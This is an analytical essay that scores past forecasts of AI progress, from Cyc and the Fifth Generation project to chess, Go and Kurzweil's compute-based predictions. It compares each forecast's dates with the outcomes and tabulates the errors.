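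In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck expected machines that reason with knowledge to become the basis of the computer industry, and warned that Japan could dominate it unless the United States responded. The warning can't be scored, because the United States did respond, partly through the research consortium Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Their expectation about the technology was wrong, because the industry of the 1990s grew on cheap general-purpose computers that did not reason with knowledge.

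By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built working parallel machines and software for them, but no computer that could hold a conversation or translate well. Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in the designs, partly because ordinary computers had become much faster, and the government gave the software away. Neural networks trained on text made good machine translation possible in the 2010s and general conversation possible in about 2022.

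### Cyc's timetable

Douglas Lenat, who worked at MCC, agreed that expert systems were too narrow. He thought the remedy was to give a program the common knowledge that people share but don't write down. He started the Cyc project in 1984 to enter that knowledge by hand.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) set out a ten-year plan. The team would choose about 400 articles, as different from each other as possible, from a one-volume encyclopedia and encode both what each article stated and what its writer assumed. One example was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To make the same inferences, a program needs the background knowledge that people react only to events they have heard of, that the deaths of famous people become widely known, and that enemies take an interest in each other. From 1988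 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained staff would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. At one paragraph per person per day, the team expected this to take about 150 person-years.

Two years later Lenat and Feigenbaum made this the first stage of a three-decade programme. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn faster by reading than from people typing. When it had read most of what humanity knew, it would have to make discoveries of its own. The first two stages, hand-coding and reading, "may each take about one decade" and would produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. If the first decade began in 1987, Cyc would switch to reading in about 1997 and reach human-level knowledge in about 2007.

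Lenat and Feigenbaum based the schedule on an estimate of how much people know. An encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, and at 30 concepts each that makes 900,000. Marvin Minsky reached a similar total by assuming that people store four new items an hour until adulthood. They concluded that about a million concepts should be enough, which would cost roughly $50 million and take about two centuries of one person's work. They knew that counting the brain's neurons and connections gave far larger numbers, but set these aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. They ranked their claims by how strongly they believed them, and put the timetable last.

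Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, a report from the middle of the project, still argued that it might finish within five years. Five years later, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the team had entered about a million statements, such as that you have to be awake to eat. The 1987 estimate was for a million concepts rather than statements, and Cyc had about 100,000 concepts. The project had also used one person-century of work instead of two. Cyc was only "moving toward the transition point" at which it could learn by reading, and Lenat now had very high hopes for the next ten years.

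The transition didn't come in those ten years either. In 2001 Lenat hoped that volunteers on the web would help Cyc reach 100 million statements by 2007. In *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), he said that most of what remained to be added belonged to special fields such as finance or oncology. But a system for finding patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic still required additions to Cyc's knowledge, much as an expert system would have. According to Liu's essay *Cyc*, the project took 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach 30 million rules, which is four times the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987. Liu also writes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence.

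Others judge the project more kindly. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, said in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context and organise hierarchies, have touched most people's lives. That may be true, but none of the forecasts that gave dates was about influence on other software.

### Did Lenat expect to fail?

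In 1995 Lenat wrote that he had begun the work "knowing we had little chance of success". Erdem's death notice, *Douglas B. Lenat* (2023), quotes him as asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". If he had written down a 5% chance of success in 1984, his Brier score would be 0.0025, which is excellent. But the 1995 remark is a recollection, and the quotation is undated. The texts from the 1980s were more optimistic. In 1985 the team admitted that it might fail "in some ways", and in 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum listed eight problems and considered none insurmountable. Lenat therefore gets no credit for the low odds.

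Lenat does deserve credit for saying in advance what would count as failure, which few AI forecasters of the time did. He and his colleagues wrote that if they could not represent an example of each type of article after a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project. They were more lenient about the most important test, whether Cyc improved other programs connected to it. If it didn't, they wrote, Cyc might not be big enough yet. A disappointing result on this test therefore could not count against the method until the knowledge base was finished, and its builders kept enlarging it for decades.

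Lenat also made a forecast about the rival method. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions". This was true of the simple word counts of the time, but by 2019, language models trained first to predict words and then on similar puzzles solved over 90% of these questions.

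Those models make Cyc's failure easier to interpret. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that a program needs an enormous amount of knowledge to understand ordinary language, but wrong that people would have to enter the first large part of it by hand, and probably wrong about the amount. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable weights. That number is much closer to the brain-based estimates that Lenat and Feigenbaum set aside than to a million, although a weight isn't a fact.

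### The warnings of 1984

At a conference in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster, which he called an "AI Winter". In his worst case, the Fifth Generation project and every AI start-up would fail within five years, and nobody would then be able to get money for AI. He thought this unlikely, and raised it as a warning so that researchers would discipline themselves to prevent it. A milder version did happen when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 and many AI companies failed over the next few years.

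Muehlhauser quotes a *Fortune* article from the same year on the views of Minsky and Roger Schank, who studied how programs could understand stories. They thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computing got cheaper, and that significant advances would have to wait for "future breakthroughs in programming".

They were right that expert systems would stall, but their reason was weaker, because it would also have applied to the method that eventually succeeded. AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, relied on a training method that had been well known since 1986 and had become far more useful because computing got cheaper and large sets of examples became available. When an old technique improves with cheap computing, a forecaster can't tell from its age whether it is near its limit or can still improve a lot. They also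 didn't name a method when they forecast what would come next, and the breakthroughs came mostly from programs that learn rather than from better ways of writing programs.

### Neural networks return

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train a neural network's middle layers. Take a tiny network with an input x, one middle unit and one output. The middle unit produces h = f(wx), where w is a weight and f is a smooth curve, and the output is y = vh, where v is another weight. If the right answer is t, define the error as E = ½(y − t)². The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of a small change in w on the error:

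∂E/∂w = (y − t) · v · f′(wx) · x

The program changes w and v slightly in the directions that reduce E, and repeats this over many examples. The calculation works for any number of layers, so the middle units can learn to detect useful features that no programmer has named. One network in the 1986 paper learned who was related to whom in two small family trees and could fill in some relations it had not seen, whereas Cyc's staff would have had to write rules to infer them.

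Supporters of neural networks offered a way to avoid the slow work of entering knowledge by hand, but they gave no timetable for matching people at vision or language. Lenat and Feigenbaum dismissively included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of elegant hopes that they expected to fail in the real world. They argued that hard problems can't be split into many small parts that run at once, just as a million people couldn't cure cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and depends on earlier results. They made an exception for fixed targets such as beating every human at chess, where extra speed might be enough. They were right about chess, but extra computing power later helped neural networks with language too.

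Neural networks read handwritten digits on cheques in the 1990s, but they did not win the main contest in image recognition until 2012, 26 years after the backpropagation paper. Language models with broad knowledge took about eight more years. A forecaster who backed neural networks in 1986 would have been right about the method but badly wrong about the timing if they had given any date before 2000.

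### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed a different successor in papers from 1990 and 1991. Most robots of the time built a symbolic model of their surroundings, planned with it and then moved. Brooks argued that this was slow and fragile, and that researchers usually did the hard part of intelligence for the machine by deciding which features of the world to put in the model. He preferred robots that relied on their sensors instead of such a model.

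Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviour, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest might keep the robot from hitting things, the next make it wander, and another send it towards places it could see in the distance. Higher layers could override lower ones, but no central program held a map or a plan. Brooks expected to reach higher intelligence by adding layers, and he argued for this from evolution. Animals took hundreds of millions of years to become good at moving and perceiving, while language and expert knowledge appeared very recently, so he concluded that these must be fairly easy once the rest is in place. Good had reasoned similarly about his lizard.

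Brooks was right that hand-built symbolic models would not produce capable robots. As for his successor, a company he co-founded began selling the Roomba in 2002, a vacuum cleaner that worked largely by simple reactions and did without a map. But the approach did not lead on to language or reasoning. Those came from networks that had no body and had learned from text, and they came before robots could do general housework. The evolutionary argument had the order backwards, at least for machines with a library of human writing to learn from. (Brooks returned to forecasting in 2018 with a long list of dated predictions.)

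### Scores

Where two counts are not mentioned separately, they agree.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation planners, 1981: computers that converse by about 1992 | Method | Language models did so in about 2022 | About −30 years | Wrong: learning did it, not logic |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983: reasoning machines become the basis of computing | Method | General-purpose computers did | Wrong | Wrong |
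| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: a program learns mainly by reading from about 1997 | Method | Cyc never did; GPT-3 did in 2020 | −23 years; −29 or worse for Cyc | Wrong: no hand-coded start was needed |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: human-level breadth of knowledge by about 2007 | Method | Cyc never reached it; language models arguably had by 2023 | About −16 years; −19 or worse for Cyc | Partly right: knowledge mattered, hand-coding didn't |
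| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: bigger neural networks are not the answer | Stall | They became the leading method | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: enough speed could win at chess | Resource | It did in 1997 | Right, no date given | Right |
| Lenat, 1995: word statistics can't settle ambiguous pronouns | Stall | Language models mostly could by 2019 | Right for word counts; wrong for learned prediction | Partly right |
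| Drew McDermott, 1984: AI funding might collapse | Warning | It partly did from 1987 | Not scored: he thought it unlikely | Not scored |
| Minsky and Schank, 1984: expert systems won't bring major advances | Stall | They stalled | Right | Partly right: old techniques can still succeed |
| Minsky and Schank, 1984: advances await breakthroughs in programming | Successor | Learning networks supplied them | Partly right, no date given | Partly right |
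| Neural-network researchers, 1986: trained networks will supply what rules can't | Successor | Images in 2012, language by 2020 | Right on the broad count; on the fine count, right for images and partly right for language | Right |
| Brooks, 1990–1991: robots with central symbolic models will stall | Stall | They stalled | Right | Right |
| Brooks, 1990–1991: layered behaviours will lead to higher intelligence | Successor | They led to robot vacuum cleaners | Wrong | Wrong: language did not need a body |

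## Chess and Go

Fast search of the kind used since the 1950s beat the world champion in chess but stalled in Go, where programmers needed two new techniques to reach the top level. Lenat and Feigenbaum doubted that extra speed would solve most hard problems, but they made an exception for chess. A forecaster might have expected speed to work for Go too, since it is also a board game with simple rules and no hidden information. Both games had ranked human players to compare programs with, and experts willing to predict when a program would win.

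### How chess programs choose a move

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of positions. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth. A move by one side is called a ply. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches, mostly by adding up the values of the pieces. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of 100 for a pawn, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming each side always picks its best move.

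With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight plies ahead means more than two trillion sequences. A shortcut called alpha-beta search removes most of them. Suppose one move guarantees the program a score of 3, but the opponent has a reply to a second move that holds the program to 2. The program can drop the second move without checking the other replies, because that move can't guarantee more than 2. In the best case, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35, with no change in the answer.

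### Search depth and playing strength

Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn results into numbers. If one player's rating is x points above another's, the expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A player with a 200-point lead in Elo rating has an expected score of about 76%. A master is rated at least 2200, a grandmaster is usually rated 2500 or more, and very few people have ever passed 2800.

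In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had it play itself at different search depths. The version searching three plies scored four points out of 20 against the version searching four, a gap of about 240 rating points. Over the depths he tried, each extra ply added about 200 points. In a later experiment, he and Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond seven plies.

These experiments offered an explanation for the rise in ratings. If an extra ply takes six times the work, it needs about 2.6 doublings of computer speed. With one doubling every two years, programs would gain a ply every 5.2 years, or about 39 rating points a year, from faster hardware alone. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) puts the actual gain at about 50 points a year. Better software and special-purpose chips could plausibly account for the difference.

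A forecaster in 1983 could have predicted when chess programs would match the best human by extending the trend in their ratings. Belle and Cray Blitz had recently become the first programs rated above 2200, which was 585 points below the highest human rating so far, Bobby Fischer's 2785. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, rates the programs of 1956 at about 800, so programs had gained 1,400 points in 27 years, or 52 a year. At that rate, they would close the gap in just over 11 years, in 1994. At 45 points a year they would close it in 1996, and at 30 points a year in 2002. The champion could improve too, and Garry Kasparov later reached 2851, a rating that programs gaining 45 points a year would reach in 1997. Moravec's figure for 1956 is a retrospective estimate, but the forecast doesn't depend much on it.

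### Forecasts for chess

Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years was 30 years too early. Later forecasters chose an easier opponent. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, describe a party at an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, where David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't, and Donald Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

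For the next five years, programs hardly improved against human players. The method still had room to improve, though it was reasonable to suspect that it was near its limit. Faster computers made it practical to search nearly all moves to a fair depth instead of only the plausible-looking ones. In 1980 Belle, which did this with special hardware, convincingly beat the more selective program Chaos in a play-off for the computer world championship. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge, an idea that many AI researchers still resisted.

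According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 in Toronto. Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat him 4–0 in 1989, which was 11 years later than McCarthy had predicted.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would "not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He had some reason to distrust the optimists, since for more than two decades people had been predicting a computer champion within ten years. But their wrong dates didn't show that the method would fail. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame*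 recounts that a panel at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the top player.

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000. He later explained that programs' ratings had been rising by about 45 points a year while the best human rating hardly moved, and that extending this trend gave a date of 1998.

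The people building the machines disagreed more than Kurzweil's line might suggest. Regan compares two papers from 1990. In one, Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had made Hitech play against itself at various depths, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach championship level "in any foreseeable time". In the other, Feng-hsiung Hsu and his Deep Thought teammates projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with much deeper search of critical lines, would bring a rating of 3400. Both groups had experimental data, but they disagreed about how far the gains from depth would continue, which the experiments at shallow depths couldn't settle.

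IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team and paid for a successor, Deep Blue, which lost to Kasparov in 1996 but won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Between the matches, its builders added more chess knowledge with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Regan places the result between the two forecasts of 1990. Deep Blue won the match, but Moravec rated it at only 2700 to 2750 with a 13-ply search. Berliner's forecast is hard to judge because it was conditional, and Deep Blue had more knowledge as well as more depth. Hofstadter's is easier to judge because Deep Blue could only play chess.

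Six games are weak evidence that a machine is better than the champion. Regan also rates players by the quality of their moves, and by that measure Kasparov played the 1997 match at about 2585. That is far below his usual level, though the margin of error is 260 points. Later programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. If the milestone is clear superiority rather than one match win, 2006 is a better date, and Kurzweil's forecast was six to eight years too early instead of slightly too late.

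### Was Deep Blue ahead of the trend?

When AI Impacts counts a jump in years of earlier progress, it subtracts the years that passed since the previous measurement. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies this to the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. It came when the association moved to faster test computers and a strong new program, Rybka, took the lead, so better programming explains only part of it.

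The Swedish list covers programs on ordinary computers, so it can't show whether Deep Blue was a jump. Moravec's 1998 data suggest that it was not, because Deep Blue fell below the line drawn through its predecessors. Public surprise at the match therefore had little to do with a sudden change in the machines, which had been improving for 40 years before they passed the human player everybody was watching.

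### Why the same method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, an eight-ply search covers about 250⁴ positions, or 3.9 billion, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Go games are also longer, with more than a hundred moves for each side.

Scoring a position was probably the worse problem. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive, which players may not settle until dozens of moves later. Programmers wrote rules for judging groups, but the rules were unreliable, and searching deeper with a bad score doesn't help much. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that faster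 processors had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs could always use them to search deeper.

Go grades show how far behind the programs were. Amateur grades rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game. At the end of 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the leading program, Handtalk, played three trainee professionals in Taiwan with an 11-stone handicap. It won two games and lost one, which put it at about 6 kyu, the level of a decent club player.

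That July the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, had told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, maybe longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go. This was a defensible view given the method of the time.

### Random games and neural networks

In 2006 programmers found a method, Monte Carlo tree search, that didn't need hand-written scoring rules. Finished games are easy to score, so the program plays a position out to the end many times with largely random moves and counts the wins. A single random game is very weak evidence, but the average over thousands shows which positions are promising.

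The program also has to decide which moves deserve more of these trial games. A widely used version, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins in n trial games that began with the move, N is the number of trial games for all moves together, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with 30 wins in 50 trials gets 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90, while one with 10 wins in 20 gets 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries the second move next, although its record is worse, because it knows less about it. As the trials add up, most of them go to the best lines, and the tree grows deep where depth is useful. Many processors can share the work, so faster hardware made Go programs stronger again.

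By 2012 the best Go programs had reached about 4 or 5 dan, stronger than most amateurs but well short of professionals. Their trial games were still crude, and the programs had to use many of them on moves a good player would immediately dismiss.

Late in 2014 programmers began to use deep convolutional networks for Go, the type of neural network that had won the image-recognition contest in 2012. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, used two kinds. A policy network, trained first on positions from strong human games and then by playing against itself, suggested a few likely moves. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. Go programs had always lacked a short list of sensible moves and a quick way to judge the result, and these networks supplied both. AlphaGo kept the tree search and the trial games, so it was a hybrid, but its advantage over earlier programs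 came from learning.

### The 2014 forecasts and AlphaGo's matches

In May 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had helped invent Monte Carlo tree search and written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat the best players without a handicap. He said maybe ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

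In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Fan was a 2-dan professional, far below the world's best. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) prefers 2017 as the date AI reached top human-level play, which reduces the error of the 2014 forecasts by a year.

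Forecasters on Metaculus adjusted quickly after the January announcement, raising their probability that a program would beat a top player during 2016 from about 30% to about 90%. Just before the Lee match, they gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning. The 30% forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, and the 64% forecast has a score of 0.13. The 30% forecast was more reasonable than it looks, because someone who expected the breakthrough soon could still have doubted that it would come within a single year.

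### How big a jump was AlphaGo?

AlphaGo was a jump relative to expert opinion, since it took two years instead of the expected ten. It is harder to establish whether it was also a jump in the ratings. AI Impacts' collection of case studies includes chess but not Go. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* quotes the group's list of research projects, which describes Go as a "particularly important" case still to measure, with an adjustment for hardware. The adjustment matters because programs at a November 2014 event listed on computer-go.info ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan.

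The best available estimate of how fast Go programs improved comes from a 2021 debate between Paul Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky about whether AI would advance smoothly or in leaps. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. He put the AlphaGo that beat Fan four or five stones ahead of the programs of 2012, with one of those stones due to extra hardware. That is close to the trend, and the best human players were only one or two stones stronger than that version of AlphaGo.

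Bostrom started from almost the same rate but got a much later date, which may be because of how he counted professional grades. On computer-go.info's scale, each professional grade is worth only a third of a stone, so a 9-dan professional is equivalent to a 9-dan amateur. Programs that improved by one stone a year from 4 or 5 dan in 2012 would reach that level in 2016 or 2017. Counting each professional grade as a full stone would give roughly a decade instead, although Bostrom didn't publish his calculation. It is easy to pick the best conversion now that the outcome is known, and the rate is uncertain as well. Programs improved by nine or ten stones in the 15 years between Handtalk's 6 kyu in 1997 and 4 or 5 dan in 2012. That is closer to two-thirds of a stone a year, which would put the milestone in about 2019.

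The versions after the Lee match were much stronger. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned without any human games and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke. Christiano put it about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At an earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so it came 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because games between versions of one program exaggerate the gap, but his final guess was still about ten years. By AI Impacts' definition, that is on the border of a moderate jump.

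Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected leaps, suspected that somebody had looked for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable. He also doubted that the earlier programs had really been as strong as 5 dan, and going from 5 dan to the level of the top professionals in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Christiano replied that his graph of the trend dated from before AlphaGo and that he used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points. His reply answers the charge of hindsight fairly well, but not the doubt about the old ratings, which rest on few games played under varying conditions.

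Yudkowsky made another point that holds however the dispute over units is resolved. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* reports his argument that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little new technology compared with earlier AI. Convolutional networks and tree search were both public by 2014, so a forecaster could have known every component and still failed to predict what they would do together.

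DeepMind soon adapted its self-taught Go system to chess. Princeton CITP rated the resulting program, AlphaZero, at perhaps 3500 in early 2018, against about 3400 for Stockfish, the best conventional program on its chart. At 50 points a year, that is a lead of two years. Much the same technique gained about ten years of progress in Go but two in chess. Christiano's explanation is that few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind spent heavily on it, whereas chess programmers had been improving their programs for decades. Chess programs also had less room to improve. One estimate puts perfect play at about 3600, so the linear trend that had held since the 1950s had to slow soon, whatever technique came next.

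### Scores

For chess, the broad and fine counts agree.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and Michie, 1968: a program beats Levy by 1978 | Not stated | Deep Thought did in 1989 | −11 years | None given |
| Levy, 1968: no program beats him by 1978 | Stall | None did | Right | None given |
| Hofstadter, 1979: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Stall | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | Wrong | Wrong: search was enough |
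| Hofstadter, 1979: programs with general intelligence might | Successor | A chess-only machine did it first | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the champion by 2000 | Trend | Happened in 1997 | +3 years; +1 from the trend line; −6 to −8 if the milestone is clear superiority | Right |
| Berliner and colleagues, 1990: depth without more knowledge won't reach championship level | Stall | Deep Blue added both | Not tested if read strictly; wrong if read as doubt about deep search | Partly right |
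| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: 14 or 15 plies bring a rating of 3400 | Resource | About 2700 to 2750 at 13 plies | Too high, probably by hundreds of points | Partly right: depth helped, but less than projected |

None of the Go forecasters named the method that would win, so the choice of count makes no difference. Errors are measured from the Lee match in 2016.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
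|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years or more | Stall | Happened in 2016 | +81 years, though he hedged | None given |
| Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years | Not stated | Happened in 2016 | +8 years | None given |
| Bostrom, 2014: about a decade at one dan a year | Trend | Happened in 2016 | +8 years | Partly right: the rate was plausible, but the remaining distance was probably shorter |
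| Metaculus, before the January 2016 announcement: 30% for 2016 | Not stated | Happened | Brier score 0.49 | None given |
| Metaculus, March 2016: 64% that AlphaGo beats Lee | Not stated | Happened | Brier score 0.13 | None given |

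## Forecasts from computing power

Kurzweil could estimate when a computer would beat the chess champion because programs and people were rated on the same scale. General human ability had no such scale, so several forecasters used computing power instead. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, extrapolated the growth of computing power to find when computers would match it, and expected human-level AI around then or some years later.

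### From a brain to a date

The roboticist Hans Moravec used computing power to forecast AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue with several decades of forecasters, retells the argument and gives 2010 as its approximate date for human-level AI. In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate to about 10¹⁴ operations a second and expected cheap computers to match it in the 2020s.

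Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for computing power sooner than he predicted. Yudkowsky says this happened in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator ran at more than three times that speed in 2002. Human-level AI did not arrive in 2002 or in 2010.

Kurzweil's version appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). As Erdil summarises it, Kurzweil put the brain at around 10¹⁶ operations a second and combined this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict human-level AI in 2029. The arithmetic is simple. If the brain needs C operations a second, a computer in year T₀ performs C₀, and computers double in speed every d years, they match the brain in year

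T = T₀ + d · log₂(C / C₀)

A $1,000 computer in 1999 performed very roughly 10⁹ operations a second. Computers at that price had to become ten million times faster, which takes 23.3 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that would take 35 years, until 2034. To get there by 2029, they would have to double in speed every 15 or 16 months.

If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power, computers need another 3.3 doublings, which adds five years at 18 months per doubling. The table shows how the date for a $1,000 computer changes with the estimate of the brain's computing power and the doubling time.

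| Time per doubling | Brain needs 10¹⁵ | Brain needs 10¹⁶ | Brain needs 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
| 18 months | 2029 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 2 years | 2039 | 2046 | 2052 |

A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by three to seven years. Changing the doubling time from one year to two moves the dates in the middle column by more than two decades. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts were therefore much more sensitive to errors about the rate of progress than to errors about the brain. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec argues that even a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. That is true if computers double in speed every year, but if doubling takes two years, the date moves by twenty.

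The forecaster must also choose a budget for the hardware. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, in 2011, so a government could buy that much computing power 18 years before his date for human-level AI. Kurzweil expected a device costing a few thousand dollars to perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critic's blog post, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and managed about 1.1 × 10¹³, and calls the prediction about 1,000 times too high. Graphics cards provided more computing power per dollar than the iMac, but still fell far short of the prediction. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, ten years after the hardware, which left some time to write the software.

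### Dates that don't depend on a method

This arithmetic doesn't require knowing how the program will work. When Moravec wrote in 1988, researchers could train neural networks only a few layers deep, and nobody expected to use vast amounts of computing to train a program before it became useful. Deep learning changed both, but it gave neither Moravec nor Kurzweil a reason to move his date. Lenat's timetable for Cyc, however, depended on a particular method, in which people entered knowledge by hand.

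Kurzweil expected the computers of 2019 to have chips made of carbon nanotubes and to spend most of their power on neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by mutation and selection. He was right about neural networks and wrong about genetic algorithms and nanotube chips, but his forecast for 2029 did not depend on any of them.

The forecast gains this robustness by leaving out almost all detail about the AI. Anyone preparing in 1999 had a date, 2029, but could not work out from 10¹⁶ operations a second that programs would learn mostly from text, or that they would write essays before they could clean a kitchen.

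Forecasts that leave out the method also rest on an unstated assumption that somebody will know how to use the hardware by the time it exists. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, the hardware for a human mind existed in 2002, but the best Go programs still lost to good amateurs then.

### The test of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contained many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements for volunteers to check. According to *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong's account of the test, he recruited the volunteers on Reddit and on Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a random order and rated as many as they liked, from "true" to "false". Because 2009 was obviously a rounded way of saying "ten years from now", a statement counted as true if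 it had come true by 2011.

Armstrong's nine assessors made 531 assessments of Kurzweil's predictions, of which 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false", 32% "false" and 11% undecided. They therefore rated 42% true or weakly true, while Kurzweil's own reviews gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) on another. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the 102 were made up of 89 predictions he rated "entirely correct" and 13 he rated "essentially correct". A separate group of volunteers was harsher than the nine, with 30% true and 57% false, but Armstrong and colleagues trust that result less because nobody randomised the order.

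Part of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked the first claim false and the second true, although the second was easy to get right. Other commenters pointed out that many of the predictions are not independent, because faster chips would make a whole group of them true at once. A forecaster can raise or lower the percentage of correct predictions by splitting a claim differently.

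Armstrong and colleagues still call 42% impressive, because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They may be right, but 42% is hard to judge because nobody scored another forecaster from 1999 on the same questions. Kurzweil did worse over a longer period. When 34 volunteers later judged 105 of his statements about 2019, about half of their ratings were "false" and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

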